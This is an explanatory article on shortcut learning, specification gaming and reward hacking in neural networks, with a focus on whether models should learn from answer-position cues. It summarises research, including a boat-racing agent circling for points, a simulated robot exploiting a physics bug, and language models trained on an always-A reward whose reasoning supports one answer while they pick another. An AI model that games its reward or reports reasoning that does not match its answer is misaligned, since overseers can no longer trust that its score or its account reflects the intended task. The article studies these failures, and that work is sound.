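# Shortcut learning and specification gaming in neural networks, and whether training should remove order cues

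## What are shortcuts, specification gaming and order cues?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure. Shortcut learning occurs when the network scores well by following a rule other than the one its designer intended. In specification gaming, a related failure, the measure itself rewards something the designer did not want. Both problems bear on a narrower dispute about whether a model should learn anything from order cues, meaning the position of an option, premise or answer.

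### Training and testing

Much of neural network training uses examples labeled with the right answers, such as chest X-rays marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network produces an answer for each example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable next time. Nobody specifies the rule for getting from input to answer, so the network learns whatever rule these adjustments produce.

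In reinforcement learning, or training on reward, the network (usually called an agent in this setting) tries things and receives a number for how well it did, rather than an answer to copy. The algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's large language models get both kinds of training, first on vast amounts of internet data and then on reward, for skills such as mathematics and coding.

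Engineers usually test a trained network on a random part of the data that they held back from training. This part comes from the same source as the training data, so statisticians call it independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The test detects a network that has merely memorised its training items, but it cannot detect one that relies on a quirk of the whole collection, because the held-back data has the same quirk. Detecting that requires out-of-distribution data, which comes from changed conditions, such as another hospital, another camera or another way of writing the questions.

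### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use this difference to define a shortcut as a rule that fits both the training data and held-back data from the same source, but fails when conditions change. The intended solution still works when conditions change because it relies on the intended feature, the property of the input that the designer wants the answer to depend on.

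Their toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. It had learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version by three of the same authors, argues that there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape, because location and shape were both valid solutions in training.

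The definition applies only if the change of conditions leaves the intended task the same, and what counts as the intended task depends on somebody's intention. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is in the eye of the beholder. Nobody will dispute the intended task in the stars and moons example, but people do disagree about it when the cue is the order of things on a page.

Animals take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart slightly different colours, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent ability disappeared. This is an anecdote, not a published experiment (the source is a conversation from the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019), but it shows the pattern well because the experimenters had mistaken performance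 in the maze for colour vision.

The pneumonia classifier is much better documented. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and about 1% of the others. The researchers trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH scans together and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

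The first figure looks less impressive given that ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, scores 0.861 on the same two-hospital test. When Zech and colleagues tested the network within each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

The researchers trained a second network only to identify the hospital from an X-ray, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the scans from the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, though most regions of an NIH image were enough by themselves to identify its source. This result shows only that the X-rays contained enough information to identify the hospital, although Geirhos and colleagues describe the pneumonia model itself as doing so.

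Better evidence that a pneumonia model uses the hospital as a cue comes from a further experiment. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia the same but varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia, but the direction is clear. The more the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on patients from the two original hospitals and the worse it did on those from Indiana.

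### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). For example, a student games a specification by copying homework to get the marks without learning the material.

The standard example from machine learning is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a video game in which most people take the aim to be finishing a race, preferably first. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well enough to serve as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to knock them over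 each time. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way up the track, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem here to how the task was specified, not to the learning algorithm, which found a way to score highly, as it should. They add that a strong algorithm may find a loophole that a weak one misses, so specifying the task correctly matters more as algorithms improve.

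Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the objective is a reward or a test score. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms and describe two overlapping kinds. The scoring can be flawed, as with the boat, or the environment can have an exploitable flaw even if the scoring is reasonable. Krakovna and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to walk exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

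Researchers use these terms differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits that a model learns during training and studies "specification gaming" as behavior in deployment. The distinction between these terms and shortcuts also varies. Geirhos and colleagues count loopholes in a reward function as a type of shortcut, while Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, treats the pneumonia classifier as a case of reward hacking.

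The terms are easily confused because in both failures a proxy stands in for what the designer wants, and the proxy agrees with the goal in the cases the designer has looked at. The hospital correlated with the disease in the scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. In CoastRunners, the score matches racing when the player is a person who wants to race. Training adjusts the network using only its score, which doesn't show that the network has learned the proxy.

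The two still differ in whether the score is right. A network that recognised pneumonia perfectly would have got a perfect score from Zech and colleagues, but more than one rule fit their data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that when two settings of the weights both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data, which one training produces depends on the biases built into the network and on chance.

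Shah and colleagues are most concerned with goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. They rewarded one agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a bot that already did so. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even as it accumulated penalties.

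With the boat, by contrast, circling the lagoon is worth more points than finishing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified one. The two problems therefore need different fixes. If pneumonia is equally common at every hospital in the training scans, the hospital no longer helps predict it, and the existing scoring rewards using the lungs instead. More racing won't fix the boat's behaviour unless the lagoon or the points change.

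### Order cues

An order cue is information that only the order or position of things carries. If someone rearranges the items without changing a word of any of them, the cue changes and everything else stays. Language models meet order cues in several places:

- The place of the right option in a multiple-choice question, which is the kind that researchers have studied most directly.
- The place of the answer in a passage. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, count 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions in SQuAD, a popular reading-comprehension set, whose answer lies in the first sentence of the passage.
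- The order of two responses that a model has to compare when it acts as a judge of other models' work.
- The order of premises in a reasoning problem. "All cats are mammals" and "Tom is a cat" support the same conclusion whichever comes first.
- The order of worked examples in a prompt. *Order Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which reordering the same examples moved the accuracy of GPT-3, an early large language model, by tens of percentage points.
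- The order of training examples. This one differs from the rest in that the model never sees the order laid out in an input; it acts through the sequence of adjustments to the weights.

A model should not necessarily ignore every order cue. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) defines order sensitivity as the extent to which a model's predictions or performance vary with the order of the options "when the ordering carries no semantic information". That condition is reasonable, but someone has to decide when it holds. The opposite property, order invariance, means that the answer stays the same however the options are arranged.

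### A quiz with a skewed key

Suppose someone trains a model on a quiz with four options per question, A to D. The right answer is A in 70% of the training questions and B, C or D in 10% each. Every label is correct, and the wording of the questions gives no hint of the letter.

Answer keys do come out skewed, though seldom by this much. *Guess where*, a study of human test makers, found that people writing single, isolated questions prefer to put the right answer in a middle position, by a ratio of up to 3 or 4 to 1. In real examinations, deliberate balancing of the key removes most of this skew. Quizzes written by language models are skewed too. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found that Llama models tend to put the right answer at A and Gemini models at B or C, while D comes up too rarely in almost every case. *Is This Collection Worth My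 LLM's Time?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o put it at B or C around 80% of the time. If a developer trains on such questions without shuffling the options, the training data will have the same skew.

"Always answer A" scores 70% on the training items and 25% on a quiz with a shuffled key. That rule is too crude to be the interesting one, because 30% of the training items count against it. A more tempting rule is to read the question and lean towards A when in doubt. Say that a model, going by content alone, gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.5, and C and D 0.1 each. On content it should answer B. Now multiply each figure by how often the key favours that place:

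- A: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- B: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- C and D: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 each

The total is 0.28, so the chance that A is right is 0.21 / 0.28, or 75%. A is therefore the better answer for an item from this quiz, and a model that sticks to B will lose marks on average. If the same question appears in a quiz with a shuffled key, B is again the better answer.

This makes the quiz hard to classify under the definitions above. In the stars and moons example, location and shape predicted the training labels equally well. In the quiz, relying on A scores better than using content alone, at least for a model that does not already know all the answers. The labels are correct, as in the spheres example, but the training score rewards using the cue, somewhat as the CoastRunners score rewards staying in the lagoon.

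In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested an extreme order cue. They used rewards to train language models on four-option mathematics questions where the right answer was always A, then tested them on 135 new questions with the answer positions shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% after training on questions with shuffled answer positions. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy when trained with the same always-A reward.

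More strangely, a smaller Qwen model often wrote reasoning that supported the right answer and then picked a wrong option, usually A. Another language model, acting as judge, found this on about 66% of test items, while a stricter check for the correct number in the reasoning found it on about 19%. This looks like a clear mistake, although A had always been the correct choice in training.

Ko and colleagues, writing about where answers appear in passages, would say that a model that learns "prefer A" from the 70% quiz is making a mistake. They grant that using position can raise the score on a dataset's own test questions, but hold that models should not learn it because nobody can guarantee that real use will have the same distribution. A statistician might reply that a regularity of 70% is evidence like any other, and that a model that ignores it loses marks. They disagree about whether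 the 70% is a lasting fact about the quizzes the model will meet or an accident of how somebody put this one together, and the training items look exactly the same in both cases.

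## Why do neural networks learn shortcuts so readily?

Leaning towards A raises the score on the 70% quiz, so we would expect a network to learn to do it. The stars and moons example is harder to explain, because the network could have scored just as well by using shape instead of location. Researchers have found several causes, and more than one can affect the same network.

### Many rules fit the same data

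D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model, which has one number for how fast the infection spreads (β) and another for how long people stay infectious (D). Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. Many pairs of values give the same growth rate and so fit the early counts equally well, but the predicted peaks can differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on the starting guess.

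D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in real networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial weights. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

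The researchers ran a similar test on BERT, an early language model, training 100 versions to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked, for many professions, whether each version rated a sentence like "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Some versions had therefore learned the gender shortcut much more strongly than others, but their ordinary test scores did not show which.

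This explains how a network that relies on a shortcut can pass the usual test, but not why networks learn shortcuts so often. If chance alone determined which rule a network learned, some networks would learn the intended rule and others the shortcut, with no general tendency towards the cruder one.

### Simple rules come first

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates the small change to each weight that would most reduce the error (called the loss) and makes that change. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strongly this procedure favours simple features (this is a different Shah from the one behind *Goal Misgeneralization*). They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes using that feature alone. The simplest features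 need only one straight cut, while a feature along which two classes alternate in five bands needs four pieces.

In one image experiment, every picture was a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half gave the answer. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures perfectly. Shuffling the digits between test pictures reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference. The photographs were also learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

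More surprisingly, networks can rely on a simple feature even when it is less accurate than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made a synthetic dataset in which the simple feature could give 95% accuracy and each of the complex features 100%. Small networks trained on it used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the simple feature was removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The bias toward simple features can therefore reduce accuracy even when test conditions are the same as in training.

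These datasets are deliberately artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work relied on such datasets because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer of units between input and output. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds a proof for XOR, a classic problem in which no single input predicts the answer, so the network has to combine two.

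Evidence also comes from less contrived images. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classifying textures learn from a few low-frequency components, roughly the broad and gradual variation in an image, even though the fine detail predicts the label better. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied language models trained on a Chinese dataset where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They identified words that occurred with one label at least 80% of the time. The word for "handy", for instance, appeared in 35 training examples, 33 of which had the same label. In all three models they trained, the loss fell faster on examples containing such words than on the rest.

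Gradient descent may not be the only cause. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which untrained networks with random weights already tended to compute simple functions. That work traced the tendency to components such as the ReLU, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

### A worked example

Logistic regression is a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if the sum is negative, and its confidence grows as the sum gets further from zero.

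Suppose the model has two inputs. The intended feature has size 1 and always matches the sign of the label, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut has size 5 and matches the sign of the label 95% of the time. Both weights start at zero.

Each example pulls on a weight by an amount equal to the input, times the label, times the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. At the start that probability is 0.5 for every example. The average pulls are therefore:

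- Intended feature: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Shortcut: 0.5 × (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5) = 2.25

After one step of size 0.1, the weights become 0.05 for the intended feature and 0.225 for the shortcut. Each feature contributes its weight times its input to the answer, which is 0.05 for the intended feature and 1.125 for the shortcut. The shortcut contributes 22.5 times as much, although it is less reliable, because its larger size both makes its weight grow faster and multiplies that weight.

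*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a general condition for models of this kind. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share α of examples, it dominates when its size times (2α − 1) exceeds the size of the intended feature. Here the product is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and the intended feature has size 1, so the shortcut dominates. In experiments on synthetic data with a range of sizes and shares, the learned behaviour changed where the formula predicts.

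In the remaining 5% of examples, the shortcut points the wrong way. In the first step, these exceptions lower the shortcut's weight by 0.125, while the other 95% of examples raise it by 2.375. The exceptions then gain influence because the model becomes confidently wrong about them. After ten steps, it gives the right answer a probability of only about 9% on an exception, compared with about 94% on an ordinary example. Each exception now lowers the weight about 15 times as much as an ordinary example raises it, but there are 19 ordinary examples for every exception, so the weight is still rising slowly.

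Meanwhile, the pull on the intended feature has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.10, because the model already gets most examples right. Carrying the calculation on, with the same step size, gives these contributions to the sum:

| Steps | Intended feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 8.4 | 1.5 |

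For more than 200 steps, the model gets every exception wrong because the shortcut contributes more than the intended feature. Once the intended feature contributes more, the model classifies everything correctly, even if someone reverses the shortcut. But the model never stops using the shortcut, which still contributes about a quarter as much as the intended feature after 10,000 steps and about 18% as much after ten times more training.

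Only the examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label correct the model's reliance on it here. If the shortcut always agreed with the label, both weights would grow in fixed proportion, and the shortcut would contribute 25 times as much as the intended feature no matter how long training lasted.

### Learning one feature removes the signal for others

The drop from 0.5 to 0.10 in that example is a case of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term for how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed it into a theory. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example produces hardly any error, so it barely changes the weights that would pick up a second feature.

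Their demonstration used points on a plane in two interlocking crescents. In one version, the crescents overlapped enough that no straight line could separate them, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the other, the researchers moved the points slightly so that a straight line just fit between the classes. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate and put its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard techniques against overfitting didn't change this.

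In this theory, feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 reduces the network's final response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the examples they help to classify. The proof covers a simplified setting with two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights.

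They also tested the idea on images, though the result is only partly useful as evidence. In Colored MNIST, a network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test. The dataset's designers had deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that read every digit perfectly would score only 75%. Colour therefore predicted the training labels better than the digit did, which is enough to explain why a network used it.

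CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, provides a cleaner test because the label is hair colour and the hair is visible. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network scored 94.6% overall but 40.4% on blond men, its worst group. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from reducing its error by growing more confident in the first feature it finds. The score for blond men rose to 83.2%, while the overall score fell by three points. This supports the theory, though the method had four settings to tune for this task, and we can't tell from the face images alone whether starvation was the only thing the penalty changed.

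Networks trained with the penalty still learned the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, one such network still used colour when the researchers erased the digits, but it had also learned the digits, and it scored 67.2% when both were present. Pezeshki and colleagues imagine a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow, so a network can learn to follow the arrows without learning chess. They don't object to the network learning the arrows, but to the fact that training then does nothing to make it learn anything else.

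### Easy features beat better ones

A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than simplicity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In the logistic regression example, the shortcut is less predictive than the other feature (95% against 100%) but more available, because it is five times as large.

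Relying partly on a less predictive feature can be sensible, because two imperfect features may predict better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data and counted only the excess reliance as shortcut bias. In their main experiments, the intended feature was 90% predictive. Networks favoured the shortcut when it was equally predictive but more available, and they favoured it even when it was less predictive if its advantage in availability was large enough. The bias grew with the number of layers.

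The effect also appeared in images of a circle and a smaller square whose colours both carried information about the label. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on the circle even when the square predicted the label better. In photographs of birds, where the bird itself was 99% predictive, networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in mismatched surroundings. Backgrounds may be such common shortcuts partly because they take up so much of the picture.

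The paper also derives a rule for how availability and predictivity trade off. If *a* is a feature's availability and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity, then a network with ReLU units is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ. For features that are 90% and 85% predictive, μ is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is roughly 1.24 times as available. The theory relies on several approximations, so this figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast for a real network. The experiments on network depth used an availability ratio of 64.

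For a linear network, the same theory predicts no availability bias, and in experiments linear models were relatively unbiased. This limits what we can conclude from the logistic regression example. In that example, the shortcut dominates early in training and then slowly loses influence, whereas with ReLU units the solution that training reaches can itself be biased.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) defines availability in a way that works on realistic datasets and doesn't need synthetic data. It measures how closely a set of labels lines up with the patterns that a given network learns fastest. Researchers could use this measure to check in advance whether, for example, the hospital is more available than the disease.

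### Maximising the margin

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that a network can rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature is simple, easy to extract and reliable.

The margin of an example is the model's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive for a correct answer and grows with confidence. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, gradient descent on the usual loss gradually approaches the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 using the smallest possible weights. For data like that in the worked example, the max-margin solution gives the shortcut zero weight. Nagarajan and colleagues noticed that this makes it puzzling that real networks learn shortcuts, and they found two explanations.

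One is that the shortcut's influence fades slowly. They prove that, in data of this kind, the shortcut's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, and that it shrinks more slowly the stronger the correlation. The last rows of the table above show the same slow decline. To check that this affects real networks, they took a balanced set of images and duplicated the examples where the shortcut worked until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin solution, yet networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the shortcut.

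The other explanation applies even with unlimited training time. Examples of a cow or a digit vary, and classifying more of them with a decent margin takes larger weights. A model that uses only the intended feature needs weights large enough to fit all the examples. A model that also uses the shortcut can classify most of them with small weights and needs the intended feature only for the few exceptions. Its weights are smaller overall, so it is the max-margin solution.

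In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with 300 inputs. One input, the intended feature, predicted the label perfectly. Another was a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training. On test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, it scored below 40%, and it was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data.

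The model memorised the exceptions, which in the simpler example had corrected its reliance on the shortcut. With 298 columns of noise, each exception has a nearly unique pattern, and the model can use that pattern to fix its answer on that one example without giving up the shortcut. New examples come with new noise, so memorising doesn't help with them. Accuracy was about 30% on test examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

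This result and the finding of Hermann and colleagues that linear networks have no availability bias can both be right, because their theory concerns two features and the whole distribution of data, with no finite set of exceptions to memorise. Real training sets look more like the noisy one behind the first result.

Puli and colleagues also suggest encouraging the model to give every example the same margin. In their setting, a model that does so can use only the intended feature, because the shortcut would raise the margin on some examples and lower it on others. They designed losses that start to rise again once a margin gets too large. On several vision and language tasks, these losses matched or beat methods that need more computation, without needing labels for the shortcut. The argument depends on the intended feature predicting the label perfectly, which is reasonable for hair colour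 in a photograph but much less so for a hard exam question.

### Which shortcuts question-answering models learn first

Position is a natural candidate for a highly available feature. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) compared it directly with other shortcuts in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the time. "Position" here means where the answer appears in a passage, not the letter of an option. Position bias in current models is a separate matter.

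In the first set of tests, the model had to find the answer to a question in a passage. Shinoda and colleagues considered three shortcuts:

- Answer position: look in the first sentence.
- Word matching: look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: if the question asks for a person, say, pick the only person mentioned.

The models were trained only on questions where all three shortcuts worked, so the data gave no reason to prefer one. They were then tested on questions where only one worked. Both models scored highest on both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions when that shortcut was answer position, and those scores rose sharply within the first few hundred training steps. Having one of the other shortcuts available also raised the score, so the models didn't rely on position alone.

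For multiple-choice questions, Shinoda and colleagues compared the shortcut of picking the option that shares the most words with the passage and question with that of picking an option that contains a telltale word. In one dataset, RACE, the word was "and", which appeared in correct options more often than expected by chance. The models relied more on shared words at the start of training and more on the telltale word by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a model may need hundreds of steps to gather evidence about a particular word, whereas this kind of model may have a built-in way to detect overlap. Which shortcut is easiest to learn can therefore depend on what the model could do beforehand. The comparison didn't include the position of the option.

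They measured how easily a model learns a shortcut using minimum description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the answers to someone who already has the questions. A model trains on a tiny portion of the data, predicts the answers in the next portion, and then retrains on all the data so far. The lower the probability it gave a correct answer, the more bits that answer adds to the total. A shortcut that the model learns quickly soon makes the answers predictable, so the total is low. Each figure below, in thousands of bits, comes from data where only the named shortcut works. Figures can be compared within a dataset but not between datasets.

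| Dataset and model | Position | Word matching | Type matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, BERT | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
| SQuAD, RoBERTa | 4.22 | 3.73 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions, BERT | 6.28 | 12.24 | 11.76 |
| NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa | 5.37 | 9.08 | 8.83 |

Position is the easiest shortcut to learn in three of the four rows. For RoBERTa on SQuAD, word matching is easier. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but starts from different pretrained weights, so the architecture alone does not determine the ranking.

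To explain why position ranks so high, Shinoda and colleagues plotted how the loss changes as the weights move slightly away from a solution that uses a given shortcut, along two random directions. Around the position shortcut, the loss was lower and stayed low over a wider region, which makes training more likely to reach it. This comparison is qualitative, and it comes close to restating that the shortcut is easy to learn. A more basic reason seems likely, though the experiments don't isolate it. A model can look in the first sentence without comparing the question with the passage, which both other shortcuts require.

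Finally, they varied the share of training questions on which a shortcut fails, and looked for the point where a model did equally well with and without the shortcut. This took 70% counterexamples for answer position, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for shared words in the options. SQuAD is already close to the 70% needed for answer position, since Ko and colleagues counted about 68% of its answers outside the first sentence. The performance gap remained at almost every proportion for word matching and type matching in passages.

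Shinoda and colleagues conclude that easier shortcuts need fewer counterexamples. They also cite a 2021 study of simple grammatical tasks by Lovering and colleagues, which found that easily extracted cues need *more* counterexamples. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails, while Lovering and colleagues looked for low error on the counterexamples. Equal scores are also a problematic target. A question that shares few words with its answer sentence is probably harder for any reader, so a gap in scores may not mean that the model is still using the shortcut. The ranking of shortcuts by how fast models learn them is therefore better supported than the advice on how many counterexamples to add.

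### The same bias helps networks generalise

A network with millions of weights could fit its training data in countless ways, most of which would be useless on new data. The usual explanation for why networks generalise is that training favours simple rules, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge while cataloguing the pitfalls of this bias. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise describe gradient starvation as potentially useful. If the strongest features still work on the test data, failing to learn weaker ones protects the network from overfitting to quirks of the training examples.

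Removing the simplicity bias does not always help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns strong and weak features at a more even pace. Both were tested on handwritten digits with an added pixel that was a misleading clue to the label. SGD's bias towards dominant features helped when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, the bias led SGD to the pixel, and Muon did better. This result revises the claim in earlier papers that the simplicity bias simply hurts in such settings.

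In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) offer a theory that covers both outcomes by treating learning as compression. A rule takes some bits to describe, but it saves bits by making the labels predictable. A complex rule is worth having only when there is enough data for the savings to exceed the bits needed to describe it. More data can therefore move a network from a simple shortcut to a complex intended feature. More data can also do harm if the complex feature is an unreliable quirk of the environment that the network would not have learned from a smaller dataset. In a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved between features along the path the theory predicts.

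In the 70% quiz, the skewed key adds an easy rule and also makes the intended one less worth learning. Without any clue, recording the right letter takes 2 bits per question. Knowing that the key favours A reduces this to about 1.36 bits, and that rule is so short that it saves more bits than it takes to state within a handful of questions. Now suppose that the knowledge needed to answer every question from its content takes 10,000 bits to store. With a balanced key, this knowledge saves 2 bits per question and breaks even after 5,000 questions. With the skewed key, once the letter rule is known, it saves only another 1.36 bits per question and breaks even after about 7,400.

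Some shortcuts are truly predictive, which is another objection to blaming the network. Image classifiers often change their answers after tiny, deliberate alterations to a picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that these alterations work because the networks use patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the label. D'Amour and colleagues cite that paper, among others, when discussing what they call structural failures, in which the best possible predictor for the training data has to include associations that won't hold in use.

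Their medical example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions that worried them. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink carried real information, and more data from the same clinic would not have taught a network to ignore it. But the classifier is meant to help before a doctor has made a diagnosis, when there is no ink. An optimiser without any simplicity bias would still learn to use the ink and the quiz's skewed key.

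## Do language models use position as a cue, and how is it measured?

Question-answering models quickly learn to use position as a shortcut when training makes it useful. Ko and colleagues trained three models on only the SQuAD training questions whose answer lies in the first sentence of the passage, then tested them on ordinary SQuAD questions.

### A shortcut made on purpose

BERT had an F1 score of 85.8 on test questions whose answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 on the others. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, from 0 to 100. BERT scored 37.5 over all test questions, but 85.1 when the researchers trained it on the same number of questions drawn at random from SQuAD, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. On questions with later answers, XLNet, which encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute positions, scored 16.8,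 and BiDAF, an older model, scored 4.3.

BERT trained on all of SQuAD, by contrast, scored 88.7 on questions whose answer was in the first sentence and 88.6 on the rest. The answer was in the first sentence about a third of the time, so training included many counterexamples to the position cue, and the cue did no visible harm to the model's scores.

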